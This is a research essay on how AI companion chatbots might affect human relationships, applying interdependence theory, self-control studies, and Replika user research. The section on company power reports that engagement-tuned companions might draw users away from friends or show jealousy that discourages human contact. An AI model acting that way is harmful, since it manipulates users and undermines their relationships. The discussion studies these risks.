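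In another of their five studies, participants imagined their partner flirting with someone else and insulting them, and spoke their thoughts aloud. Those who had to speak at once voiced more violent thoughts than those who waited ten seconds. In a third study, participants decided how long their partner would have to hold painful yoga poses. People who had just done a tiring attention task chose longer times than people who hadn't, but only if their partner had given them negative rather than positive feedback.

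Only the last of the five studies tested practice. Forty students rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how likely they would be to become physically aggressive in 20 upsetting situations, such as being ridiculed by their partner. For the next two weeks, 14 of them used their non-dominant hand for everyday tasks such as brushing their teeth and opening doors. Another 15 watched their speech during the day, saying "yes" instead of "yeah" and never starting a sentence with "I". The other 11 had no exercises. When the students rated the situations again, the average rating had fallen by 1.08 points in the hand group, 1.11 in the speech group and 0.03 in the group with no exercises.

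The result is striking because the exercises had nothing to do with partners or anger. But the groups were tiny, and the students were predicting how they would behave in mostly hypothetical situations. Those who trained had also spent two weeks making an effort for the researchers. The researchers told them the exercises were unrelated to the laboratory tasks, but some may not have believed this and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Luchies and her co-authors noted in 2011 that no other study had yet shown that training self-control helps relationships.

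### What became of the muscle

The training and yoga studies drew on the strength model of self-control, which the psychologist Roy Baumeister and others developed from the late 1990s. In this model, self-control is like a muscle. It tires temporarily with use, which is called ego depletion, and grows stronger with exercise.

If self-control works like a muscle, an evening with a chatbot that needs nothing should leave someone with more patience for a partner that night, but years of such evenings should leave their self-control weak. *High-Maintenance Interaction* (Finkel, Campbell and colleagues, 2006) supports the short-term prediction. After an interaction that took a lot of effort to coordinate, people showed weaker self-regulation on a task they did alone.

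*A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016), by Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, later cast doubt on ego depletion. Its many co-authors included Keith Campbell, who also co-wrote the 2001 accommodation paper. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource*, Baumeister and his colleague Kathleen Vohs questioned whether the replication's procedure captured depletion.

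Vohs then led a larger test using tasks that specialists in depletion had proposed. *A Multi-Site Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) reports results from 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. In some laboratories, participants wrote a story either freely or without using any word that contained an A or an N, and then answered questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has. The difference between the tired and rested groups was 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. It means that a randomly chosen rested person would outperform a randomly chosen tired one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This analysis excluded 30% of participants under rules fixed in advance. With everyone included, the difference was 0.08 standard deviations and barely statistically significant.

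Other recent projects have found more support for the theory. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) found a small but significant effect of 0.10 among 1,775 people. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, suspected that most experiments hadn't tired people enough, so they used a demanding task lasting 30 to 40 minutes. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, they found effects of 0.31 to 0.35, which means a rested person would outperform a tired one about 59% of the time.

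Long, strenuous effort probably impairs self-control for a while, and brief effort has little or no effect. That fits the common experience of being impatient with a partner after a bad day. But these later projects measured performance on puzzles, estimates and reaction tests, and nobody knows whether a replication of the same size would reproduce the earlier findings about couples.

For the ability prediction, the other half of the muscle comparison matters more. *Does Self-Control Training Improve Self-Control?* (Friese, Frankenbach and colleagues, 2017) pooled 33 randomised studies with 2,616 participants, including the 40-student study. Training lasted two weeks in most of the studies. On average, it improved self-control by 0.30 standard deviations. When the researchers corrected for disappointing results that had probably gone unpublished, the estimate fell to between 0.13 and 0.24,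 and the lowest figure was not distinguishable from zero.

The size of the effect also depended on how researchers did the study and on who they were.

| Features that went with larger effects | Average effect | Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested after a tiring task | 0.60 | Tested without one | 0.21 |
| Baumeister or a known collaborator involved | 0.51 | Other researchers | 0.22 |
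| Control group did nothing | 0.43 | Control group did another task | 0.23 |
| Published | 0.37 | Unpublished | 0.13 |

Only the differences in the top two rows are statistically significant. The 2009 experiment had all four features in the left-hand column, because Friese and colleagues list Nathan DeWall as one of Baumeister's collaborators, so it is the kind of study most likely to overestimate the effect of training.

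More demanding tests have found no benefit from training. In Lee and Kemmelmeier (2017), *How reliable are the effects of self-control training?*, people used their non-dominant hand more for two weeks and did not improve on a physical test, on the colour-naming task or in their own reports. On aggression, *Is Practicing Self-Control the Key to Reducing Aggression?*, an article from the International Society for Research on Aggression, counts only two earlier experiments. Both had encouraging results, but their control groups did no training. *Twelve weeks of self-control training does not reduce aggression* describes a longer trial in which the control group had its own task. Training made no difference to aggression after four or twelve weeks, and the data favoured the view that it has no effect.

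These results do not undermine the link between a person's general self-control and how much they accommodate, which does not depend on comparing self-control to a muscle. They also do not undermine the finding that people respond better when they have a few seconds to think. But there is no good evidence that exercising self-control in everyday life strengthens it in general, so there is no good reason to expect that spending time with a chatbot that never requires accommodation would cause a general decline.

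A narrower version of the ability prediction could still be true. All 33 studies tested far transfer, in which practice at one thing improves something quite different, but someone who stops accommodating misses practice at accommodation itself. Friese and colleagues note that people who train their working memory sometimes improve on other memory tasks, but rarely on anything else. Practice at answering insults calmly could help people answer later insults calmly, even if brushing their teeth with their non-dominant hand doesn't.

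Programmes for people who have been violent towards a partner teach the relevant skills more directly, with mixed results. *Emotional skills and health assessment in interventions for intimate partner violence perpetrators* reviews 15 randomised trials. In one, participants reported better anger management and less potential for violence a month later. In another, men in the control group were more likely to reoffend. A third found no significant differences. These programmes combine practice with instruction and often with treatment for other problems, so they show little about the effect of practice alone.

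### Rehearsing a quarrel with a chatbot

A chatbot can provide this more specific kind of practice if its makers design it to be difficult. Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023) built *Rehearsal*, a system that plays the other person in a conflict, such as an angry customer. After each message, users get feedback on their approach and can see how the character would have responded to a different one. The system draws on a theory of negotiation in which threats and appeals to rules tend to provoke more of the same, while discussing each side's needs tends to calm the conflict.

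Forty people recruited online watched a four-minute video about the theory and received a written summary. Half of them also practised three conflicts with the chatbot. The whole training was limited to 25 minutes. Everyone then had a conflict by text chat with one of the researchers, in a scenario they hadn't seen. The researcher, who didn't know which participants had practised, opened aggressively, retaliated against threats and gave way when a participant repeatedly cooperated. The table shows how often, on average, participants used each approach in their ten messages.

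| Approach | Practised with the chatbot | Video and summary only |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing either side's needs or concerns | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Proposing a solution | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Threatening or coercing | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Appealing to rules or rights | about 0 | 0.5 |

The drop in threats is the result closest to accommodation, because participants were answering someone who had been rude to them first. Those who had practised learned to argue better, but they did not make significantly more concessions. On a quiz about the theory, they averaged 13.8 out of 20 and the others 11.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence that practice changed behaviour is stronger than the evidence that it increased knowledge. One participant who had only watched the video wrote that the strategies were easy to read about but "a lot harder to implement and stick to".

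Two of the twenty people who practised hardly used the cooperative approach, although they did fairly well on the quiz. One said that the other person had been rude from the start and added, "I did not want them to get their way." This participant seems to have understood the approach but been unwilling to use it.

Behaviour towards a real person did change, but under favourable conditions. The test came straight after the training, in the same medium, with a stranger who was playing a part and rewarded cooperation. A partner of ten years may not give way after three considerate messages. No one knows whether the effect lasted until the following week. The practice group also got individual feedback, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of practice from the benefit of coaching.

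The system's design shows why an ordinary companion chatbot would be a poor teacher. Shaikh and colleagues had evaluators compare it with a language model that had only been told to act out a conflict. The plain model gave way too quickly, offering solutions even when the user had made no attempt to resolve anything. It was about as convincing as the full system for the first three turns, but less so as the conversation went on. Another version stayed angry whatever the user did. To learn which approaches work, users need a character that softens in response to good ones. The tests used GPT-4, and newer models may well hold their ground better, but someone would still have to choose that behavior.

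*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Difficult Conversations* (2026) proposes using chatbots to prepare for conversations that people are reluctant to start. This could give someone more practice with real people, because they would have a conversation they would otherwise have avoided. The ability prediction therefore applies only to time with an AI that requires no accommodation and takes the place of people who do.

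### Adolescents, who have had less practice

Most adults who start using an AI companion have already spent years practicing accommodation with partners, relatives and flatmates. The prediction that AI companions reduce the ability to accommodate holds for them only if an established skill fades with disuse. A fourteen-year-old may not have the skill yet, so the prediction could hold simply because they miss the chance to learn it. Companion chatbots could therefore affect adolescents' ability to accommodate even if adults keep theirs.

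Research on this is at an early stage. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers with AI companions or an interest in them. Some posters described rehearsing relationships with a chatbot, and others described chatbots replacing people. The researchers see a risk that companions' constant, uncritical availability will make it easier for young people to avoid negotiation and disagreement, and so leave them fewer chances to practise both.

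Their data can't show whether this happens. A language model estimated from the text whether each writer was likely to be aged 13 to 17, and nobody verified the ages. The search favoured posts about attachment combined with distress or social difficulties, so it would have found troubled users even if they were rare. The posts also don't measure how well anyone handles a disagreement. A teenager may turn to a chatbot because they already find other people difficult, and the data can't distinguish this from a chatbot making the difficulty worse.

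Research on childhood offers mixed evidence for the concern. Luchies and colleagues describe a New Zealand study in which children whom an examiner had rated as impulsive and restless at three reported more conflict and less trust in their close relationships at 21. So part of what makes someone a difficult partner is visible long before their first romantic relationship. But the trait can change. Friese and colleagues cite a review of programmes that teach self-control skills to children and adolescents, which found an improvement of 0.32 standard deviations and a similar reduction in delinquency.

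Those programmes teach techniques, such as thinking about a tempting object in a way that makes it less tempting. They don't show that adolescents learn to accommodate just by having to put up with people. Adolescents already have to put up with siblings, parents and classmates they did not choose. A chatbot would need to replace much of that contact before practice became scarce, which is more likely for a teenager who has withdrawn from other people than for one who chats to an AI for half an hour at bedtime.

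The ability prediction has weak support before anyone studies AI companions directly. Ability does seem to matter for accommodation, and the Rehearsal experiment makes it plausible that people can improve with the right kind of practice. But the training experiments don't show that people get worse without practice, because they all gave people extra practice rather than taking away what they already had.

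## What the theory predicts for people who depend on an AI companion

The prediction about ability depends on an assumption about practice that is not part of interdependence theory. Three other predictions follow from the theory's own concepts: what people expect, what they could have elsewhere and what they have invested. All three treat contact with a chatbot as something like a relationship. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) draws on fifty years of research on close relationships between people to examine how far this is true.

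### What contact with a chatbot has and lacks

Smith and colleagues use a definition from a 1983 book by Kelley and others, in which two parties have a relationship if each affects the other. The relationship is close if that influence is strong, frequent and long-lasting, and covers many kinds of activity.

Chatbots easily meet the frequency requirement. Nineteen Replika users in one survey averaged two to three hours a day. Sessions with XiaoIce, Microsoft's companion chatbot, grew from an average of five conversational turns in its first version to 23 in its sixth. Contact can also last. In another survey, 92 users had been with their chatbots for an average of about six months. The range of activities is narrower. People talk to chatbots about science, sex and the news, but they can't share a meal or bring up children with them.

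Chatbots mostly influence their users, with little influence in return. Some users change their habits on a chatbot's advice, but they can change only what it writes back. Smith and colleagues expect technology to remove some other shortcomings. Replika users had complained of having to remind it of their names, but chatbots' memory was already improving, and robots may one day provide touch, though neither better memory nor a body would give a chatbot needs.

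In a survey, 101 Replika users reported more closeness, satisfaction and support with Replika than with a close friend, a colleague or an acquaintance. They rated only a close family member as highly. The respondents had chosen Replika and stayed with it. In an experiment, participants talked for 20 minutes to a person face to face, a person online or Replika. The Replika conversations were the most positive in tone, but participants liked the human partners more and found them more responsive. Smith and colleagues suggest that people value being chosen by someone who could have chosen otherwise.

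Their main reservation is that chatbots make only superficial requests, so the user has nothing to negotiate. Another person's wishes can surprise and change someone, whereas many chatbots adapt to the user. AutoPal, for example, becomes more extroverted when a user claims to be an extrovert. The user also has nothing to sacrifice. Smith and colleagues cite research in which people felt better after sacrificing for a partner, and in which people who supported others lived longer. In the UBC Psychology article *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, a researcher named Li says that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back".

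Sacrifice has mixed effects in couples, however, so someone who sacrifices less may be no worse off. A user with a partner and two children also has plenty of chances to give and compromise. The lost benefits matter if the chatbot replaces people or changes how the user treats them. The four predictions concern those changes.

### Higher expectations

Suppose, for illustration, that someone's partner gives them outcomes worth 6. Their comparison level is 4, their best alternative is worth 2 and their investments are worth 3. Satisfaction is then 6 − 4 = 2, dependence is 6 − 2 = 4, and commitment is 2 + 3 − 2 = 3. The partner could also be a close friend, because Rusbult, Martz and Agnew (1998) list friendships among the settings in which researchers have applied the investment model.

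*Resisting Temptation* (Johnson and Rusbult, 1989) quotes Thibaut and Kelley's argument that the more satisfying a relationship has been, the higher the standard a person applies to any new one. If an AI companion counts as a relationship, months of its prompt and patient attention should raise that standard, which the theory calls the comparison level. Satisfaction is the outcomes a person gets from a relationship minus the comparison level. For example, if a human partner provides outcomes of 6, a rise in the comparison level from 4 to 5 lowers satisfaction from 2 to 1, though the partner has not changed.

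Smith and colleagues write that frequent contact with a passive chatbot could alter what people expect of relationships in general. Keeler and Murphy (2026), in *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, suggest that other people might also seem less competent by comparison. Some older evidence shows that a comparison can affect judgements even without a relationship. Johnson and Rusbult describe a 1980 study by Kenrick and Gutierres in which men who had seen extremely attractive women rated potential blind dates as less attractive. The men were judging strangers' looks, and a ten-year marriage may be much less sensitive to such comparisons.

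Whether commitment also falls depends on the version of the model. In the simple equation, it drops from 3 to 2. In the Rusbult (1980) version, the comparison level cancels out and commitment stays the same, so the expectations prediction applies only to contentment, not to staying, accommodating or sacrificing.

The prediction could also fail if people judge machines by a separate standard. Manoli and colleagues found that users became deeply attached to chatbots while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. A man who knows that the chatbot's patience takes no effort may not blame his wife for losing hers. He might even compare her favourably with the chatbot, if he values her attention more because she has other demands on it.

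Higher expectations can also be good for people. Someone whose earlier partners were cruel might have a comparison level of 1 and feel satisfied with outcomes of 2. If a considerate chatbot raised that level to 4, the person would become justifiably dissatisfied with those outcomes. In the 1991 surveys, students who expected more of relationships accommodated more, so high expectations do not always go with bad behaviour.

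### Better alternatives

An AI companion might also make it easier to imagine life without a partner, because being alone with something to talk to at midnight may be better than being alone without it. Suppose this raises the value of the best alternative from 2 to 4.

| | Before the AI | Expectations rise | Alternatives improve as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes from the partner | 6 | 6 | 6 |
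| Comparison level | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Best alternative | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Investments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Satisfaction | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dependence | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Commitment | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Commitment, 1980 version | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Zero has no special meaning on this scale, so the person in the last column has not decided to leave. They are less committed than before, and in both versions of the model the better alternative accounts for most or all of the drop.

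The theory predicts that lower commitment changes behaviour through the transformation of motivation. In the earlier example, when John gives Mary's outcomes a weight of 0.5, retaliating against her rude remark is worth 2 to him and a constructive reply is worth 3, so he replies constructively. If his commitment falls and the weight drops to 0.25, retaliation is worth 2.5 and the constructive reply 2, so he retaliates.

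The theory doesn't specify how much the weight falls when commitment falls. If John's weight had dropped only to 0.4, the constructive reply would still score higher, by 2.6 to 2.2. Commitment could therefore fall a long way without changing his reply in a particular quarrel, and a small further fall could then change it. A study of only mild insults might miss the effect, because mild insults have low thresholds.

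The 1997 experiment on sacrifice is the best evidence for the first part of this chain, but the alternative in that experiment was a person to date, and a chatbot might not have the same effect.

#### Counting need by need

Rating someone's alternatives to a relationship with a single number may exaggerate what a chatbot can replace. In 1992, Stephen Drigotas and Rusbult proposed that people's dependence on a relationship reflects how well it meets each important need compared with the best alternative for that need. *Need Fulfillment and Stay-Leave Behavior* credits their paper with linking need fulfilment to commitment, and distinguishes personal needs from relational ones because the two may have different effects on whether people stay.

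Suppose someone has five equally important needs: to be listened to, to have company on outings, to have physical affection, to get practical help and to feel secure about the future. Their partner meets each need at 6, and the best alternative meets each at 2. A chatbot that listens very well raises the alternative for being listened to from 2 to 7. The average alternative rises from 2 to 3, so dependence on the partner falls from 4 to 3. If being listened to matters as much as the other four needs combined, the average alternative rises to 4.5 and dependence falls to 1.5. The alternatives prediction should therefore be strongest for people who mainly want a partner to talk to, and weak for those who mainly want practical help, such as sharing the rent and the school run.

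#### Having both

Most alternatives to a partner compete with the partner. A person usually can't start a second romance without endangering the first, but they can keep a chatbot whether they stay or leave. The chatbot's effect on that choice therefore depends on how much it would add to life with the partner compared with life without them.

In the example, life with the partner is worth 6 points and life alone is worth 2. If the chatbot adds 2 points to life alone and nothing to life with the partner, the gap shrinks from 4 to 2. If it adds 2 points to both, they become 8 and 4, and the gap stays at 4. The person needs the partner less only if the chatbot adds more to life alone than to life with the partner, which is likely when it supplies what the partner already supplies. *Artificial Intelligence and the Psychology of Human Connection* draws the same distinction, between substituting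 for human ties and enhancing them, in the principles of a general model of AI in social life.

The chatbot could also improve the relationship. No partner can meet every demand, and a partner may be asleep, bored by office politics or tired of hearing the same worry. If a person takes such conversations to a chatbot and the couple's evenings go better as a result, outcomes from the partner might rise from 6 to 7. Even if alternatives also rose from 2 to 3, satisfaction would be 3 and commitment would stay at 3 (3 + 3 − 3). The benefit depends on which conversations the person moves. Both partners may be happy for a spreadsheet problem to go to the chatbot, but a person who discusses the marriage there could leave the partner unaware of what is wrong.

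The relationship researchers Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel treat this as an open question. In *Deep Dive*, an episode of their podcast about romantic AI, they ask Karney and the psychologist Paul Bloom whether someone with a human partner can build an emotional connection with a chatbot ethically and constructively. They also ask whether chatbots will weaken or improve the social skills people need with one another.

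#### When committed people look away

Commitment can protect a relationship by making alternatives look worse. Johnson and Rusbult reanalysed Rusbult's 1983 data and found that, among students who stayed with their partners, ratings of other possible partners fell over seven months from about 5 to 2.6 on a nine-point scale. Among those who eventually broke up, the ratings rose to 5.7.

They then asked 278 students with partners to evaluate a supposed applicant to a campus dating service. When the students were judging for themselves and might meet the applicant, the least committed expected a relationship with a very attractive applicant to be fairly satisfying, rating it 6.4 out of 9. The most committed rated it 3.5, about the same as a relationship with an unattractive applicant. In a third study, the researchers randomly assigned 76 students to imagine being more or less committed to a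 partner. The more committed group rated their attraction to a good-looking stranger at an average of 2.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the less committed group.

Johnson and Rusbult could not fully rule out that less committed people inflate their alternatives, because they had no ratings from neutral judges. But in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Petit concludes that the research as a whole supports the view that committed people devalue theirs. *The commitment calibration hypothesis* (1999) adds the condition that people devalue an alternative when the threat it poses is in proportion to their commitment.

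An AI companion could escape this defence. In the 1983 data, students who stayed with their partners lowered their opinion of rivals but did not significantly lower their opinion of spending time without a partner. Johnson and Rusbult had expected this because solitude is less threatening than a rival who is physically present. A committed person may readily disparage a chatbot that plays a lover, but they have no reason to disparage one they think of as a pastime. That chatbot can make being alone more attractive without their noticing any conflict.

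The third study also makes surveys harder to interpret. If a survey finds less commitment among people who like their AI companion, they may like it because they were already less committed.

#### Leaving a bad relationship

The same calculation shows how a chatbot can help someone leave a bad relationship, which most people would welcome. Suppose someone's partner treats them badly, and the relationship gives them outcomes of 1, below their comparison level of 2. They have nowhere better to go, so their alternative is worth 0. Their investments are worth 3. They are dissatisfied (1 − 2 = −1) but dependent (1 − 0 = 1), and their commitment is −1 + 3 − 0 = 2. If a chatbot raises the alternative to 2, dependence falls to −1 and commitment to 0. They may then stop making excuses for the partner and leave.

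How much a chatbot can help depends on why the person stays. Smith and colleagues note that chatbots can give emotional support and information but can't provide labour or money. A chatbot could help someone who stays because nobody else listens, or who doesn't know where to find legal advice. Someone who stays because they can't pay rent alone also needs material help. Chatbots also make mistakes in emergencies. When researchers sent over a thousand messages about crises to five companion apps, more than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky.

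### Fewer investments in people

Someone who spends their evenings with a chatbot and tells it their secrets has less time for their partner and may have less they still want to share. Keeler and Murphy describe a similar process in which people socialise less because chatbots provide the benefits of a relationship without the effort of maintaining a human one.

A couple would keep the investments they have already made, such as their house, their friends and everything they told each other last year, but their investments would grow more slowly if one of them started confiding in a chatbot instead. Suppose that person's investments would have risen from 3 to 5 over the next two years but stay at 3. Commitment ends up 2 points lower than it would have been, though it never visibly falls. Detecting this would require a comparison with similar people who had no chatbot, because comparing the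 same person before and after would miss it.

Disclosure also affects satisfaction. In the account of intimacy that Smith and colleagues use, people come to feel close when one reveals something and the other responds with understanding and care. A partner who never hears about the frightening test result cannot respond well to it. The partner may also notice the silence and confide less in return.

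This prediction assumes that the time and disclosures would otherwise have gone to people, which is sometimes false. In interviews, some Replika users said they had told it secrets that they had told nobody else. If they would otherwise have kept those secrets to themselves, telling Replika did not replace confiding in a person. The amount of time may also be small. In a two-week study of new Replika users, average daily use fell from 20 minutes on the first day to about ten from the third day onwards, which would take little time from a marriage. The nineteen established users averaged two or three hours a day, which must replace some other activity, but that could be watching television rather than spending time with people.

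### Skills and habits

The ability prediction, which has only weak support so far, is about people who rarely have to accommodate. Keeler and Murphy's "use it or lose it" concern is slightly different, because it is about people who rely on chatbots to help them deal with others. Someone who has a chatbot write every apology may lose the skill of apologising even if they apologise often.

Keeler and Murphy also suggest that people who treat chatbots in a coldly instrumental or abusive way might start to treat other people worse. Interdependence theory can explain this without assuming that people lose any skill. Someone who considers only their own outcomes with a chatbot harms nobody, so they have no reason to transform their motivation. This self-interested response might become habitual, as couples' responses to each other can. But people already behave differently with a boss, a child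 and a video game, and Smith and colleagues consider it unknown whether bad behaviour towards chatbots generalises.

The opposite effect is possible for people who avoid others out of anxiety. One Replika user quoted by Smith and colleagues reported doing things they had once been afraid of, and said, "I blossomed after I met my Replika." An undemanding companion could lead such a person into more situations where they have to accommodate other people.

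### Pets, therapists and television characters

People have long had attachments that require little compromise. Smith and colleagues note that people feel close to celebrities and fictional characters, who can't return the feeling. A dog doesn't hold grudges, and a therapist doesn't expect the client to listen to the therapist's troubles. If low demands were enough to make people dissatisfied with one another, these attachments should have done so already.

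| | Replies to what the person says | There at any hour | Needs care | Likely to challenge the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | Not in words | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Therapist | Yes | No | No, but needs paying | Yes |
| Television character | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI companion | Yes | Yes | No | Seldom |

A pet is tolerant, but its owner still has to walk it and pay the vet, so the owner makes sacrifices without having to negotiate. A therapist comes closest to giving the attention an AI companion gives, but only for perhaps an hour a week, and often uses that time to discuss how the client treats other people. The client also knows that patience is part of the therapist's job, so it is easy not to expect the same of a spouse.

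That separation may be harder for people who treat a chatbot as a friend or lover. In one survey of 145 Replika users, 88% called the chatbot their "partner", the same word they would use for a human one. These users are self-selected, but the prediction about expectations is also most plausible for them. The comparison with a therapist or a television character probably fits better for someone who sees a chatbot as a clever diary.

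Therapy also ends, usually by plan. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) identifies the lack of natural endings as a potentially harmful feature of AI companions, and describes Replika users who feel guilty about leaving one idle. It compares this with the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s that died if its owner neglected it, which distressed many children. Some Tamagotchis instead grew up, found a mate and left. Designers therefore partly decide whether a digital companion has needs and whether the relationship ends.

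The comparisons suggest that low demands alone are probably not very harmful. AI companions are unusual because they combine low demands with personal replies at any hour. No earlier attachment in the table is a good test of that combination, so the long history of pets and television gives only limited reassurance.

### Power and the company behind the chatbot

In a human couple, the partner who would lose less if the relationship ended tends to have more power, because they can more easily threaten to leave. The sociologists Waller and Hill called this the principle of least interest. In *Developmental and Dyadic Perspectives on Commitment in Adult Romantic Relationships*, Oriña calls the person with less to lose the weak-link partner.

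A chatbot has nothing to lose, so the user's dependence is entirely one-sided. Such dependence on a human partner would be alarming, but a chatbot has no wishes of its own to impose. The company that makes it does have interests of its own, including revenue from its users as a group. Losing any one user would hardly affect the company, while that user may have come to need a particular character with a particular history. The company therefore has the power that the principle would otherwise assign to the chatbot.

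Replika's users experienced this in 2023, when the company temporarily removed erotic role-play. In research described by Smith and colleagues, negative posts on Reddit increased for nearly a month afterward, and users who felt that their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. The company could make the change for everyone in a single update, while a human partner who wanted such a change would have had to discuss it and risk a breakup.

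The theory also implies that a company could benefit from weaker human ties. For many users, the best alternative to an AI companion is human company. If the AI is worth 4 and human company 6, dependence on the AI is −2. If human company falls to 3, dependence rises to 1 without any improvement in the product. A company that adjusts a chatbot to increase usage might unintentionally end up with one that draws people away from friends, because those people use it more.

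Knox and colleagues list commercial incentives and the pursuit of engagement among the possible causes of harmful traits in AI companions, and note that Microsoft explicitly optimised XiaoIce for engagement. The traits they discuss include high attachment anxiety and jealousy, which could lead a companion to discourage its user from seeing other people. They offer hypotheses, for others to test, about how such traits could lead to harms that include poorer human relationships. They judge harm against both life without the AI companion and life with a more responsibly designed one, so a lonely user could be better off with a jealous chatbot than with none, but worse off than with one that encouraged them to phone a friend.

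Commercial pressure does not always favour heavy use. A flat subscription brings in the same amount from someone who chats ten minutes a day as from someone who chats three hours, and the second user costs more to serve. A company with such a plan mainly wants to keep people from cancelling, which it could do with a product they find helpful or one they feel unable to leave. Eastwick and Finkel also asked their guests how corporate interests affect the likelihood that chatbots will help or harm people.

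### What each prediction depends on

The predictions can fail separately, because each depends on a different premise about the user or the chatbot.

| Premise | What fails if the premise is false |
|---|---|
| People judge human partners by the standard a chatbot sets | The expectations prediction |
| A chatbot supplies things the partner supplies, so leaving costs less | The alternatives prediction |
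| Time and disclosures given to a chatbot would otherwise go to people | The investment prediction |
| People get worse at accommodating without regular practice | The ability prediction |
| Less committed people accommodate and sacrifice less | The last step of the alternatives prediction, and any effect of lower investment on behaviour |

Someone could accept the evidence that commitment affects behaviour but reject the prediction that a chatbot weakens commitment by serving as an alternative to a partner, because a chatbot can't hug anyone. A chatbot could also weaken a couple's commitment without making them less polite to each other, if both were brought up to be polite.

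All four predictions also depend on users finding the chatbot rewarding for long enough to affect their other relationships. Smith and colleagues report that interest often declines, especially when researchers assign people to use a chatbot. A chatbot that bores a user within two weeks sets no standard for other relationships, offers no real alternative to them and takes little time away from them.

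These predictions depend only partly on the premise that AI companions require no accommodation. If companies made chatbots that acted offended until the user apologised, the ability prediction would lose its basis, and the expectations prediction would weaken because the chatbot would no longer set such an easy standard. The investment prediction would be unaffected, since people would still be spending time with the chatbot instead of with other people. The alternatives prediction might become stronger, because some people would find a chatbot with opinions better company than one that always agrees.

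## Commitment among people with Replika and ChatGPT partners

The predictions about AI companions assume that people can depend on a chatbot in the theory's sense, because it gives them more than they think they could get elsewhere, and that it requires almost nothing in return. People who say they love a chatbot, or have married one in a role-play, are a good group for testing both assumptions. If they don't depend on chatbots, casual users are unlikely to.

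### Satisfaction, investments and alternatives on Replika

Ray Djufril, Jessica Frampton and Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick studied 29 people with romantic partners on Replika, 20 men and nine women aged 16 to 72. They used the investment model, in which satisfaction and investments strengthen commitment and good alternatives weaken it. In *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children with AI*, Petrova (2025) reports that the researchers recruited participants from online communities for Replika users, asked them open-ended questions and looked for recurring themes in their written answers.

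Many users were very satisfied. They said Replika made them feel loved and desirable, and they could tell it things without fear of judgement. They mostly complained that it had no body, gave no practical help and sometimes produced generic replies. In The Star's *The rise of digital love* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa, Djufril compares these relationships to people's bonds with pets, because neither a pet nor a chatbot has an agenda of its own.

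Participants had also invested a good deal in their relationships. Some had confided past abuse or suicidal thoughts. One woman had spent six weeks training her Replika to treat her as she liked, according to The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies*. Others had role-played weddings and pregnancies. A role-played pregnancy is an investment in Rusbult's sense because a user who leaves loses the whole story, even though starting one takes no effort.

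When participants compared Replika with past or present human partners, they often favored Replika. Several married participants said that Replika met needs their spouses did not. In *What It's Like To Date An AI Chatbot*, Mendelson (2025) reports that one woman said any future partner would have to meet the standard her Replika had set. Her remark fits the expectations prediction, in which a chatbot raises the user's comparison level. But it is one person's remark, and she may have already wanted such a partner, since users shape their Replikas to their own taste.

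Someone who gets a lot from a chatbot, has put a lot into it and sees no better alternative depends on it in the theory's sense, so the study shows that such dependence exists. It can't show how common this dependence is, because the participants were enthusiasts who volunteered. Even among them, only slightly more than half described a deep emotional relationship, according to The Star. The study also doesn't test the investment model, because written answers don't provide the scores needed to check whether satisfaction, investments and alternatives predict who stays.

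### The removal of erotic role-play in 2023

Until early 2023, people who paid about $70 a year for Replika could make it a romantic partner and have sexually explicit conversations with it. In early February, users noticed that their Replikas had started changing the subject. Luka, the company behind the app, had not announced the change, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man named Butterworth who had been with his Replika, Lily Rose, for three years and had marked them as married in the app. Lily Rose began rebuffing him too. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, said the app no longer allowed adult content.

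Petrova attributes the change to complaints about overly aggressive messages from the chatbot, while *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users* links it to an Italian regulator's finding on 3 February that Replika had broken European data-protection law. Luka later restored the feature, but only for existing users, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Replika*.

The ban reduced what many users got from the relationship, but not what they had already invested in it. Almost all of the 29 participants said the ban had hurt them. One man compared it to hearing someone he loved suggest that they just be friends, and another said he had cried every night for a week or more. Many stayed anyway, though most of those affected should have left if satisfaction alone kept people with a partner. Some became more committed, including one participant who changed the relationship's status to "married"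 during the ban and role-played a wedding and honeymoon.

The investment model can explain this. Years of disclosures and shared stories were still tied to one character that no rival app could supply. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, the researcher Rocha says that Replikas seem most human when their writing is specific, playful and personal. If so, a new chatbot with the standard personality would be a poor replacement. Rusbult (1983) saw a similar pattern in her entrapped students, who kept investing in relationships that brought them little extra satisfaction.

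The sample probably exaggerates how loyal users were. The researchers recruited people who still thought of themselves as having a Replika partner, so they would have missed most users who had quit in disgust. PC Gamer reported at the time that some users were looking for other apps.

### Whether staying was accommodation

Many Replika users appeared to accommodate when their partners abruptly rejected them, responding with patience and comfort. One recalled hoping that the chatbot "would someday be herself again", which closely matches loyalty, the passive constructive response in Rusbult's scheme.

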